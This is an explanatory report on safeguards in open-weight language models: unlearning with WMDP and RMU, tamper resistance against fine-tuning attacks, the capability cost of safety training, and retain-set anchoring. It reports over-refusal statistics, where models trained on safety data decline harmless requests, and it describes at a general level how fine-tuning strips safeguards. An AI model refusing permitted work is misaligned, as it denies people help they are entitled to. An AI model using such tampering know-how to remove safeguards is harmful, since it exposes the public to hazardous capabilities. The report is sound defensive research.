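# Safeguard strength and general capability in open-weight language models: retain-set anchoring and capability collapse

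## Background: safeguards in models whose weights are public

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Companies in China, the United States and Europe release open-weight large language models, and the best of these models are not far behind closed models, which users can reach only through a company's servers. On DeepSWE, a software-engineering test, Amazon (2026) measured 77.9% for the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro and 71.3% for Anthropic's closed Opus 5.5. But on Amazon's own unpublished coding tasks, Opus 5.5 scored 85.3% and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 58.6%.

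Developers add safeguards to these models by training them to refuse dangerous requests or to lack dangerous knowledge. Because the weights are public, other people can remove these safeguards with further training. Tampering means altering a released model's weights or internal activations, and a safeguard's tamper resistance is how well it survives a stated set of tampering attacks within a stated budget. Training for tamper resistance often makes a model worse at harmless tasks. The usual remedy is to keep the model's internal activations on harmless text close to those of a frozen earlier copy, but this only partly works.

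### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Its weights are the numbers that determine the prediction. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are active at a time, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

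The weights are arranged in a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a vector (a list of numbers) for every token, uses its own weights to compute a new vector, and passes that to the next layer. These vectors are called activations, and they depend on the text, even though the weights stay fixed while the model runs. Changing the weights can alter the activations on any text, including texts that nobody considered when making the change.

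Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller body of text. At each step, the training program measures how badly the model predicts a batch of examples (the loss), works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, and makes that change. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of memory in a large model. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) avoid most of that memory use. The original weight matrix W stays frozen, training adjusts two thin matrices, B and A, and the model uses W + BA in place of W. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in full fine-tuning.

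### Controls that stay behind on the developer's servers

The developer of a closed model can use safeguards beyond the model's own training. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, list input and output filters, customer identity checks, monitoring for misuse, and withdrawal of a model that turns out badly. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an updated version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

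A filter is a separate program that checks the prompt before it reaches the model, or the reply before it reaches the user. Users cannot avoid the filter when the model runs on a company's server, but they can leave it out when they run the model on their own machines. Monitoring also fails on private machines, because the developer receives no record of the conversations. Filters released with open weights are still useful, because honest businesses that build on the model may want them.

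Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that once a model's weights are public, the remaining risk depends largely on whether its safety training survives further training by someone else.

### Refusal and knowledge removal

Refusal training makes refusal a model's most likely reply to a dangerous question, but the model may still contain the knowledge needed to answer. Knowledge removal aims to leave the model unable to answer. One way to attempt this is unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model that already has it.

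An attacker can overcome refusal by changing the model's disposition, but overcoming real ignorance requires teaching the model a technical subject and having the texts to do it. This distinction is less clear in practice because unlearning may not produce real ignorance. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that current techniques obscure hazardous knowledge but leave it in the model. Developers find out whether the knowledge is gone or only hard to reach by tampering with the model, not by asking it questions.

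Unlearning requires two sets of text. The forget set contains the knowledge or behaviour the safeguard is meant to suppress, and the retain set contains harmless text on which the model should behave as before. Some papers use the same names for test questions. For example, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the TAR training method, scores a model by its errors on a "forget" exam and its correct answers on a "retain" exam.

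The test of forgetting is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. It is a proxy because the questions cover expert knowledge related to the hazardous material but not the hazardous material itself, on the theory that a model without that expertise will also lack the dangerous knowledge. A safeguard that lowers the WMDP score therefore probably removes some legitimate expertise too.

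Researchers most often measure general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Questions in WMDP and MMLU have four options, so random guessing scores 25%. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, has up to ten options per question, and guessing scores roughly 10%. A model that falls from 65% to 45% on MMLU loses half of its margin above random guessing, although its score drops by less than a third.

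Refusal tests measure how a model responds to harmful requests, not what it knows. Researchers use another model or a scoring rubric to judge how far each reply complies. StrongREJECT, one such measure, scores each reply from 0 to 1.

### The developer moves first

Tamirisa and colleagues set the problem out as a contest between a defender and an adversary. The developer applies a safeguard G and releases a model with weights θ_G. The attacker, who has unrestricted access to those weights, turns them into new weights θ′_G. Only then does anyone take the safety score that counts. If S stands for safety (errors on WMDP, say) and C for capability (correct answers on MMLU), the developer wants all of the following:

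- C(θ_G) is high: the released model is useful.
- S(θ_G) is high: the released model is safe as it comes.
- S(θ′_G) is high after every strong attack in a broad range.

The developer gets no second move. A patch issued after release reaches only people who choose to install it.

Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so a defence can at most make removing it laborious. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore assume an attacker with limited compute, for example enough for 500 steps of fine-tuning. They reasonably exclude attackers who could spend a large fraction of what the original training cost, because such attackers could train their own model without safeguards.

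A claim of tamper resistance means little unless it states how much training the attacker was allowed, and the amounts tested in the literature are modest. Papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. Casper and colleagues find that when others attack the same defences, the best withstand several hundred training steps. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

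It is also not obvious which attacker's budget to use. Most people who download a model have neither the skill nor the wish to retrain it, but Tse and colleagues point out that a single well-equipped team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the altered copy for ordinary users to download and run. The relevant budget is then that of the most capable attacker willing to share the result.

Suppose a developer overwrites every weight with random noise. The resulting model scores 25% on WMDP, and an attacker with 500 training steps will not restore the expertise, because that would mean training a language model from scratch. By the safety score alone, this is a perfect safeguard both before and after the attack, but the model is useless because it also scores 25% on MMLU and cannot write a sentence. Tamirisa and colleagues use this limiting case to argue that any evaluation must cover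 both tamper resistance and general capability.

A safeguard method can suppress hazardous knowledge partly by damaging the model's general capability, even if its inventors didn't intend this. Imagine two safeguarded models that both score 27% on WMDP after an attack, but one scores 62% on MMLU and the other 33%. The first has mainly lost the hazardous knowledge that WMDP tests. The second has lost most of its general knowledge, and its low WMDP score may be no more than a by-product of that loss. Real defences show this pattern to some degree. According to Casper and colleagues, those that withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to greatly reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

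### Three different things called capability

A claim that a defence "preserves capability" may refer to any of three quantities, and a good result on one does not imply a good result on the others.

Benign capability, written C(θ_G) above, is how well the safeguarded model performs harmless tasks before anyone tampers with it. Most papers on defences report it, often as a single MMLU score.

Fine-tunability is how well legitimate users can still train the model for harmless purposes, which is why many of them choose open weights. Tse and colleagues mention adaptation to languages with little training data, to regional contexts and to specialised professional work, and Meta recommends software for further tuning in its announcement of Muse Spark Open. However, a hospital teaching a model its terminology and an attacker removing a safeguard run the same kind of program on different data. A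 defence that makes the weights hard to train at all could therefore prevent the hospital from adapting the model, even if it leaves the MMLU score at release unchanged.

The hospital can also weaken safeguards unintentionally, since harmless fine-tuning sometimes erodes them. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for comparing defences under many attacks, classifies this as accidental tampering.

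How much an attacker gains also depends on how capable the model remains after the attack. Fine-tuning aimed at a safeguard can damage the rest of the model, which may then agree to every harmful request but be unable to help with any of them. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the most harmful settings of each attack without regard to general ability, some of the resulting models looked dangerous by the compliance score but had lost much of their competence. Their main results therefore include only attacks that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by at most 10% of its original value.

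High benign capability and high fine-tunability are good for users. Whether high capability after an attack is also good depends on who modified the model. A developer might want a model to lose its capabilities when an attacker tampers with it, and some researchers design safeguards to have this effect, but a customer would not want ordinary fine-tuning to cause the same collapse.

### What developers report

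Few developers of leading open-weight models have published tests of how well their safeguards resist tampering. Casper and colleagues took the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face, the main public repository for models, that had released foundation models in 2025, and read the documentation for each one's most downloaded model family from that year. Six of the ten documents mentioned curating training data for safety, and none mentioned training for tamper resistance. Only the documentation for gpt-oss reported tampering tests. Casper and colleagues caution that the survey measures disclosure, since developers may do things they don't write down. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) lists Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and xAI's Grok 1 as having no tamper-resistant safeguards.

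OpenAI reported the gpt-oss test in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025). It fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity and compared the result with other models. The altered gpt-oss still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" level for biological risk. The test measured how dangerous the model could become, not whether its safeguards held. A model with no durable safeguard can pass such a test if it isn't capable enough to worry about, so the test offers less reassurance as open-weight models improve.

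Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a fine-tuning study of worst-case capabilities among the checks on its Inkling models, so gpt-oss is no longer the only case of such a study. As with gpt-oss, the company asked whether Inkling would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, and it concluded that this was unlikely. In November it withheld the weights of a successor until outside safety testing was complete, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026).

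The Chinese developer Z.AI has also shifted toward safeguards, at least in writing. Its GLM-4.5 was among the models in the 2025 survey whose documentation mentioned none of the safeguards that Casper and colleagues looked for. A year later Z.AI staff co-authored the framework by Tse and colleagues, which calls worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before open release. Tse and colleagues report that vetted security partners evaluated GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before the company published the weights.

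No common standard requires developers to do the same. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy review covering the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, found large differences in safety practice between developers and no widely adopted rule for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly. When Meta released Muse Spark Open in October 2026, it wrote that it had given the model additional safety post-training because the weights would be public, and that the results showed strong safeguards. The announcement doesn't mention testing whether those safeguards survive fine-tuning, and it refers readers to a model card and a forthcoming report for detailed results.

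## Why safety training damages unrelated abilities

A language model uses the same weights to name a capital city, conjugate a verb and describe a virus, so training that changes one of these abilities can change the others. A short calculation on a single layer shows when this happens and how large the effect is.

### How an update for one fact reaches another

Most of a model's weights belong to linear layers. A linear layer takes an activation vector a, multiplies it by a weight matrix W and passes on the output y = Wa. After the model has made a prediction, the training program works backwards through the layers and computes an output gradient g for each of them. This is a vector with one number for each entry of y, giving the change in loss for a small rise in that entry. The change to W that raises the loss fastest is the output gradient times the input activation. For a text F from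 the forget set and a small step size η, unlearning by this rule adds

ΔW = η g_F a_Fᵀ

to the weights. The entry in row i and column j of this matrix is the i-th number of g_F times the j-th number of a_F, multiplied by η.

Now feed the changed layer a harmless text H with activation a_H. Its output moves by

ΔW a_H = η (a_F · a_H) g_F.

If the two activations are perpendicular, the dot product a_F · a_H is zero and the layer treats H exactly as before. Otherwise the output for H moves along g_F, the direction that worsens prediction on F. Whether this worsens prediction on H too depends on H's own gradient. For a small step, the loss on H rises by about

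η (a_F · a_H)(g_F · g_H).

Replacing H with F gives the rise in loss on the forget text. If the vectors for the two texts have the same lengths, the harm to H divided by the harm to F equals the cosine similarity of the activations times the cosine similarity of the gradients. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones.

If the activations had a similarity of 0.9 and the gradients 0.8 (both invented figures), suppressing F would harm H 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% as much as it harms F. If the gradient similarity were only 0.1, the harm would be 9%, even though the activations are nearly identical. A negative product would mean that unlearning F slightly improves H. In a whole model, these effects add up over many layers and tokens, and the approximation gets worse as the weights move further from their starting values.

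A large forget set makes the problem worse. Suppose 1,000 forget texts have the same output gradient, and each text's activation is the sum of a shared part c and a part unique to that text. All these parts are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. The combined update raises the loss on each forget text by 1,001 units, 1,000 of which come from the shared part. An update meant to remove 1,000 separate facts therefore mostly affects what the texts have in common, and it also raises the loss on a harmless text whose activation is just c by 1,000 units.

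In real models, activations on hazardous and harmless text overlap considerably. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on hazardous biology texts and found the 50 directions, out of about four thousand, along which they vary most. These directions also account for 36.4% of the variation on harmless biology text. Some correspond to broad subject words such as "virus" and "RNA", and others to "the", "a" and "in". Along the strongest of these directions, activations vary about four times as much on hazardous text as on harmless text, but all four existing unlearning methods that the paper examined concentrated their updates in these directions.

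Swapping F and H doesn't change the product of similarities, so harmless fine-tuning can damage a safeguard through the same mechanism. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) describes a score that measures how much a fine-tuning update overlaps with the parameters that safety behaviour depends on. With full fine-tuning, the score separated datasets that broke safety from those that did not, even when the dangerous ones looked benign. It was less reliable for low-rank adapters.

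### Paris and Madrid

In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) measured this spillover in Llama-3.2-1B, a small open-weight model, as part of their case for CIR, their unlearning method. They report that unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" weakens "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as much as it weakens the fact about France.

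The 84% is the cosine similarity between the weight update that would unlearn Paris and the one that would unlearn Madrid. For one layer and one token, this equals the product of similarities derived above, so it is a good predictor of the harm from a first small step. It does not mean that recall of Madrid fell by 84%, or by 84% as much as recall of Paris. The drop in recall would also depend on how strongly the model had stored each fact and how long the unlearning continued.

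The other comparisons suggest that the update depends heavily on sentence structure. The Paris fact scored 54% in German, 48% in Spanish, 16% in Russian and 4% in Portuguese. So by this measure, unlearning the English sentence about France does far more harm to an English sentence about Spain than to the Paris fact in Portuguese. More distant English facts scored around 8%, with 10% for salt containing sodium and 8% for diamond containing carbon. "The library is quiet" scored −1%, and false statements about capitals were hardly affected.

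Sondej and Yang explain the pattern by noting that training can make "Paris" a less likely next word in many ways. The model could lose the link between France and Paris, but it could also lose the meaning of "capital", or the habit of following "is" with an answer. Training on the loss alone does nothing to favour the first of these. A test of one sentence in a small model can't establish a general rate of damage, but the contrast between 84% and 8% suggests looking for damage in closely related texts. For hazardous biology, those are texts on ordinary biology, and a general exam may miss the damage if it contains few questions on that subject.

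### Losses that have other causes

Overlapping updates are only one reason test scores can fall after safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also lists the choice of training data, badly specified objectives, poorly calibrated refusals, optimiser settings and the sensitivity of the benchmarks. These causes call for different remedies, so it helps to separate them.

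Narrow training data can cause forgetting whatever its subject. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 1,000 refusals. Training rewards only refusals in a particular style, so the weights shift toward predicting them, even if the model gets worse at algebra. One way to test for this cause is to keep the safety lesson but change the wording. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, had a model restate safety examples in its own words before training on them. With 600 examples, reasoning accuracy was 29.0% when none were rewritten and 66.4% when all were. The rewritten examples kept the requests and refusals, so much of the loss must have come from training on text unlike the model's own.

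Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, usually because they resemble harmful ones. A user who asks how to kill a process on a Linux machine wants help with software, but a model that has learned to react to the word "kill" may decline. The model still has the knowledge and might supply it if the user rephrased the question. Researchers measure over-refusal with sets of such prompts, most often XSTest. Xie and colleagues found that their starting model answered all the harmless XSTest prompts, but only about half after training on either of two common safety datasets.

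Over-refusal depends strongly on whether the training data include harmless requests with helpful answers. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a model trained with such examples to one trained without them. Adding the examples cut false refusals from 47.7% to 22.3% on average across three tests, while the safety score fell from 99.0% to 96.1%. The model had refused only 4.7% of these harmless prompts before any safety training, so the examples only partly solved the problem. A good score on one measure can also accompany a poor score on the other. A model trained on the SafeChain dataset falsely refused just 2% of the time, but its safety score was 59.3%.

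A change in the form of a model's answers can also look like lost knowledge. Benchmark programs search the model's output for a final answer and mark the question wrong if they can't find one. A safeguard can lower the score by shortening the model's reasoning, making the model ramble past the length limit, or changing how it states its choice. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats sensitivity to prompt format as one of the main limits on what can be concluded from a benchmark score.

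The results of Xie and colleagues show signs of this. Their starting model, s1.1-7B, scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro before any safety training, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model it was built from, scored 57.4%. The test allowed 5,000 tokens for reasoning and answer combined, and a model that reasons at length can run out before it answers. After training on a safety dataset called R1-ACT, the score fell to 4.3%, less than half the score expected from random guessing. Many of the model's replies must therefore have contained either no answer or one that the scoring program could not recognise. Testers can distinguish these cases from a lack of knowledge by counting refusals, unfinished replies and unreadable answers separately from wrong answers.

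### The safety tax in reasoning models

Researchers have long used the term "alignment tax" for the general ability that a model loses to safety training. The clearest measurements come from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took s1.1-32B, a Qwen model that other researchers had trained to reason, and fine-tuned all its weights for five passes over 1,000 safety examples. They tested two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a fixed, short piece of reasoning and a refusal. SafeChain contains long reasoning that leads to a safe reply.

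The reasoning benchmarks were AIME24 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH500. For safety, a classifier counted the model's harmful answers to 1,000 harmful prompts. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Reasoning average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
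| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered reasoning accuracy by 31 points, leaving the model worse than before it learned to reason. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7 points. The AIME figures are coarse, since the exam has 30 questions and the fall from 40% to 30% is only three of them, but accuracy fell on the other tests too.

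It is hard to say how much of the performance loss from DirectRefusal is lost ability. All thousand training examples contained the same brief thinking, and a model that thinks this briefly about competition mathematics will fail even if it could still solve the problems with longer reasoning. The much smaller loss with SafeChain fits that explanation, although SafeChain also improved safety less.

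Huang and colleagues repeated the GPQA test on two other reasoning models. Training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on SafeChain lowered its score by one point and reduced harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. The same training lowered LIMO32B's score by eight points, while harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. LIMO32B became no safer, so at least in that case, the loss was a side effect of further training on this particular data rather than a result of greater safety.

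### How much of the loss the 2026 methods recover

DGR, the rewriting method of Xie and colleagues, changes only the data. The model rephrases each example, and a filter rejects rewrites that are too long or that comment on the task instead of doing it. SAVeR² changes the training method to reinforcement learning, in which the model generates replies and a grader scores them. It also mixes safety prompts with mathematics, coding and general questions. The table gives average accuracy on general tests, in per cent. The two groups used different tests, so only scores in the same row can be safely compared.

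| Starting model and method | Before safety training | Ordinary safety training | With the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, DGR on DirectRefusal | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 |
| s1.1-7B, DGR on STAR-1 | 57.8 | 40.7 | 44.1 |
| s1.1-7B, DGR on R1-ACT | 57.8 | 21.1 | 42.3 |
| s1.1-32B, DGR on DirectRefusal | 68.4 | 47.0 | 60.1 |
| DeepSeek distilled 7B, SAVeR² | 65.5 | 61.8 | 64.8 |
| DeepSeek distilled 14B, SAVeR² | 73.4 | 72.5 | 73.8 |

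For SAVeR², "ordinary" means the same reinforcement-learning algorithm with a single safety score as its reward.

DGR recovered about three quarters of the loss from DirectRefusal on the 7B model but only a fifth of the loss from STAR-1, a more carefully built dataset that had done less damage. With DGR, safety on DirectRefusal fell slightly, from 99.5% to 96.3%.

Before updating the weights, both SAVeR² and OGPSA, the method in Sun and Zhang's paper, compute a second gradient from a sample of general tasks and remove the part of the safety gradient that lies along it. Suppose the safety gradient is (3, 4) and the general gradient points along the second axis. Training then uses (3, 0), which leaves the general loss unchanged to a first approximation. The safety loss now falls by 9 units for each unit of step size, instead of 25. Protecting general abilities therefore slows safety training,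 especially when the two gradients overlap a lot. OGPSA removes the overlapping part whether it would help or harm general abilities, while SAVeR² removes it only when the safety step would make reasoning worse.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues tested OGPSA on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two successive rounds of safety training. Ordinary training lowered the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 67.3% to 43.3%. With OGPSA, the score was 57.7%. MMLU fell only from 71.1% to 69.0% under ordinary training, so reporting MMLU alone would have hidden the 24-point drop on IFEval. On a Qwen model, ordinary training lowered IFEval from 64.3% to 51.9%, while the score with OGPSA was 64.0%. However, OGPSA left that model's MMLU score lower than ordinary training did.

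OGPSA protects the abilities that its sample represents. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues computed the general gradient from a dataset about truthfulness, the model kept its accuracy on short factual questions but followed instructions less well than with no protection. Using separate gradients for truthfulness and helpfulness gave a better balance. Developers can instead penalise changes to the model's activations on harmless text, but this approach also depends on what that text contains.

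A related method confines safety updates to directions that leave general tasks unaffected. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) apply it to reinforcement learning in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*. They report no loss of accuracy in mathematics, coding or instruction following when using 40% of the human-annotated data in a public safety set.

SAVeR² has the best averages in the table, but on the 7B model its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7% while other scores held or rose. Gradient projection does not account for most of the benefit. When Sun, Liu and colleagues switched it off, MATH500 fell from 93.1% to 90.6% and LiveCodeBench from 33.7% to 32.5%. The ordinary method lost less than four points on average, so there was little room for improvement.

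How much safety training reduces a model's other abilities seems to depend heavily on the starting model and the training recipe. Both groups trained models on the STAR-1 safety data and tested them on MATH500. In one group's experiments, s1.1-7B's score fell by 27 points, from 81.4% to 54.3%, while in the other's, the DeepSeek 7B model's score fell by about 2 points, from 92.8% to 90.4%. This difference makes it hard to treat any single figure as the general effect of safety training.

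All the safety scores in this comparison come from prompting the models, not from tampering with them. A safeguard that also resists tampering may do more damage to unrelated abilities.

### Whether some cost is unavoidable

Huang and colleagues concluded that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" between reasoning and safety, though they limited this claim to safety training done after reasoning training. Later results are evidence against even that limited claim. Xie and colleagues trained a low-rank adapter for s1.1-7B on rewritten DirectRefusal data, and the model scored 98.7% on safety and averaged 59.2% on reasoning, slightly higher than before the training. SAVeR² on the 14B model also shows no average loss. A large loss of reasoning ability is therefore not inevitable, though small losses may remain in abilities that nobody tested.

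In the single-layer calculation, removing a harmful ability is certain to damage a harmless one only if both must use the same parameters in the same way. When either similarity is zero, the spillover is zero. *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) builds a general theory on a similar idea. It assumes that abilities correspond to directions in activation space and defines the tax rate as the squared projection of the safety direction onto the space that capabilities occupy. The rate is 0 when the angle between the safety direction and that space is 90 degrees, 0.25 at 60 degrees, and 1 at 0 degrees. The theory gives the tax rate for any angle, but the angle in a given model must be measured experimentally.

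Some overlap is probably unavoidable because models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so a single number in an activation often helps represent several. Still, much of the overlap in a trained model can be separated. Sondej and Yang used the fact about Rome and Italy to identify which parts of the Paris update were likely to harm knowledge of other capitals. When they blocked individual weights, the remaining harm to the Madrid fact was 33% of the remaining effect on a paraphrase of the Paris fact. Blocking whole rows and columns of the weight matrices cut this to 5%.

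Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested the role of overlap more directly by building models with different amounts of it. They trained six small models, each with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia. In the standard model, every article could update every weight. In the others, for 20% to 100% of the training steps, biology articles updated only a small reserved group of weights, and the model processed a tenth of the remaining articles with that group switched off. This made biology more distinct from other subjects in the models' activations. Wybitul and colleagues then applied the same three unlearning methods to all six models, using the same data, and compared the damage at an equal degree of forgetting.

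Under two of the methods, the models with the most distinct biology knowledge had about a quarter of the standard model's damage. Under the third, the damage was lower by a factor of 1.3, and the error ranges overlapped. The changed training may have altered other properties of the models, but this is the best evidence that overlap causes the damage and that the amount of overlap isn't fixed. The result is less useful to a developer whose model is already trained, because the separation happened during initial training.

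A developer may be able to avoid more of the damage to general capability with refusal training, which can leave the model's knowledge in place, than by removing knowledge that has legitimate uses. In the Wikipedia experiment, unlearning biology harmed performance in medicine, chemistry and earth science more than in distant subjects. Better-separated training reduced that damage under two of the three methods, but biologists and medical researchers need some of the same knowledge. If a developer puts that shared knowledge in the forget set, even a perfectly precise method will remove it for both groups.

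## How anchoring to a reference model on harmless text works

Retain-set anchoring limits the damage to unrelated abilities by penalising changes in the model's activations on harmless text. The developer measures these changes against a reference checkpoint, a frozen copy of the model usually saved just before the safety training. Papers usually call the penalty a retain loss, and TAR, the tamper-resistance method of Tamirisa and colleagues, includes one.

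### One training step

A typical step goes as follows:

1. The training program picks a batch of text from the forget set and another from the retain set.
2. It runs the retain text through both models and records the activations at one or more chosen layers. Each token x now has two vectors per layer: h(x) from the model in training and h_ref(x) from the frozen reference.
3. It subtracts one vector from the other and measures the length of the difference, written ‖h(x) − h_ref(x)‖. Many methods square this length. The average over all tokens is the retain loss.
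4. It runs the forget text through the model in training and computes the safeguard's own loss, the forget loss.
5. It adds the two losses, with a weight α on the retain loss, and changes the trained model's weights to lower the total. The reference never changes.

At the first step, the model being trained and the reference model are identical, so the retain loss is zero. If the loss uses the squared distance, its gradient is also zero, and the forget loss alone determines the first update. The retain loss starts to affect training only after the activations on harmless text have changed.

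If training changes nothing after layer 7, and the distance at layer 7 is zero for every token of a text, the later layers receive the same input as before and the model's predictions on that text don't change. Other text has no such guarantee, so the developer relies on the same overlap that caused the problem. An update that reverses the shift on an encyclopedia article also tends to reverse it on other text with similar activations. Text that resembles nothing in the retain set gets little of this protection.

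### How much movement remains

A small example shows what the penalty can achieve. Suppose a single number t describes how far training has moved the activations, and that forget text and retain text always move together. The forget loss is lowest at t = 10 and the retain loss at t = 0. With a squared penalty, the total loss is

(t − 10)² + a t².

The derivative of the combined loss, (t − 10)² + at², is 2(t − 10) + 2at, which is zero at t = 10/(1 + a). The activations therefore end up at 5 if a = 1, at 1 if a = 9, and at 0.1 if a = 99. Some displacement always remains, because the slope of t² shrinks to zero as t does, while the forget loss still has a slope of −20 there.

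With an unsquared penalty, the total is

(t − 10)² + b|t|.

The minimum is now at t = 10 − b/2, so b = 4 gives t = 8, and the displacement is zero for any b of 20 or more. The slope of b|t| stays at b however small t gets, so a finite penalty can completely cancel the pull of the forget loss. But t = 0 also means that the model's behavior on the forget text hasn't changed, so the model has no safeguard. With one parameter, the penalty can only trade forgetting against staying close to the reference model.

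Now add a second parameter, s, which moves the forget text but not the retain text. The forget text moves by t + s and the retain text by t, so the total with a squared penalty is

(t + s − 10)² + a t².

Both terms are zero at t = 0 and s = 10, whatever the value of a, so both aims can be met in full. But training doesn't go straight to that point. Starting from zero with a = 9 and a step size of 0.05, the first step moves both t and s to 1, because the penalty has no slope yet. The next two steps take t to 0.9 and 0.82, and s to 1.8 and 2.53. Training first disturbs the model's behavior on harmless text and then gradually restores it, so a run that stops early leaves some of the disturbance in place.

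Real models lie somewhere between the two examples. Suppose that each unit of s also moves the retain text by k units. Unless k = 1, which makes separation impossible, both losses can still reach zero, at s = 10/(1 − k) and t = −10k/(1 − k). For k = 0.5 this means s = 20 and t = −10, and for k = 0.9 it means s = 100 and t = −90. The more the two kinds of text overlap, the larger the changes needed to separate them, and a short training run may not make changes that large.

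### RMU

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) together with the WMDP test. Its full loss is

L = mean ‖h(x_F) − c·u‖² + α · mean ‖h(x_R) − h_ref(x_R)‖²,

where x_F stands for tokens of forget text and x_R for tokens of retain text. To make u, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each entry of the activation vector and scales the result to length 1. It does this once and keeps u for the whole run. The constant c sets the length of the target.

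The first term pushes the activation for every hazardous token towards the same vector. The later layers then receive nearly identical inputs whatever the text was about, and the model gives wrong or meaningless answers. Li and colleagues analyzed an earlier version of the method and found that it worked by making the activations longer, and that the direction of the target mattered little. In Yi-34B, activations on hazardous text grew sharply after about 200 steps. Activations on harmless biology and computing text stayed roughly the same length as in the reference model, even though the retain loss did not include that text.

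The target direction u has to stay the same throughout training. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, explain that two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular. If the program drew a new u at every step, each step would pull the activations in an unrelated direction, and the activations would stay aligned with the original model's.

Li and colleagues computed both losses at a single layer and updated only the MLPs in that layer and the two before it. MLPs are the blocks that process each token separately, and many researchers think they store factual knowledge. Li and colleagues used layer 7, c = 6.5 and α = 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, and layer 15, c = 300 and α = 350 for Yi-34B.

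RMU suppresses hazardous knowledge even with a retain weight of 1,200. In the one-parameter example, that weight would leave less than a thousandth of the intended displacement, and the model would forget nothing. The activations on hazardous text must therefore move much further than those on the retain text, which means the model has something like the example's second parameter.

The choice of retain set affects how easily training can separate it from the forget set. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology papers and harmless code as retain sets, but RMU worked better with Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They suggest that retain text similar to the forget set reteaches the model what it is meant to forget. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) cites a substantial word overlap between the forget and retain sets, 20.8% for biology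 and 27.5% for cybersecurity. Wikitext makes training easier, but it gives the model little guidance on which parts of biology to keep.

The table shows each model before and after RMU. WMDP and MMLU scores are percentages, and MT-Bench is a conversation test that GPT-4 grades on a ten-point scale.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
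| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

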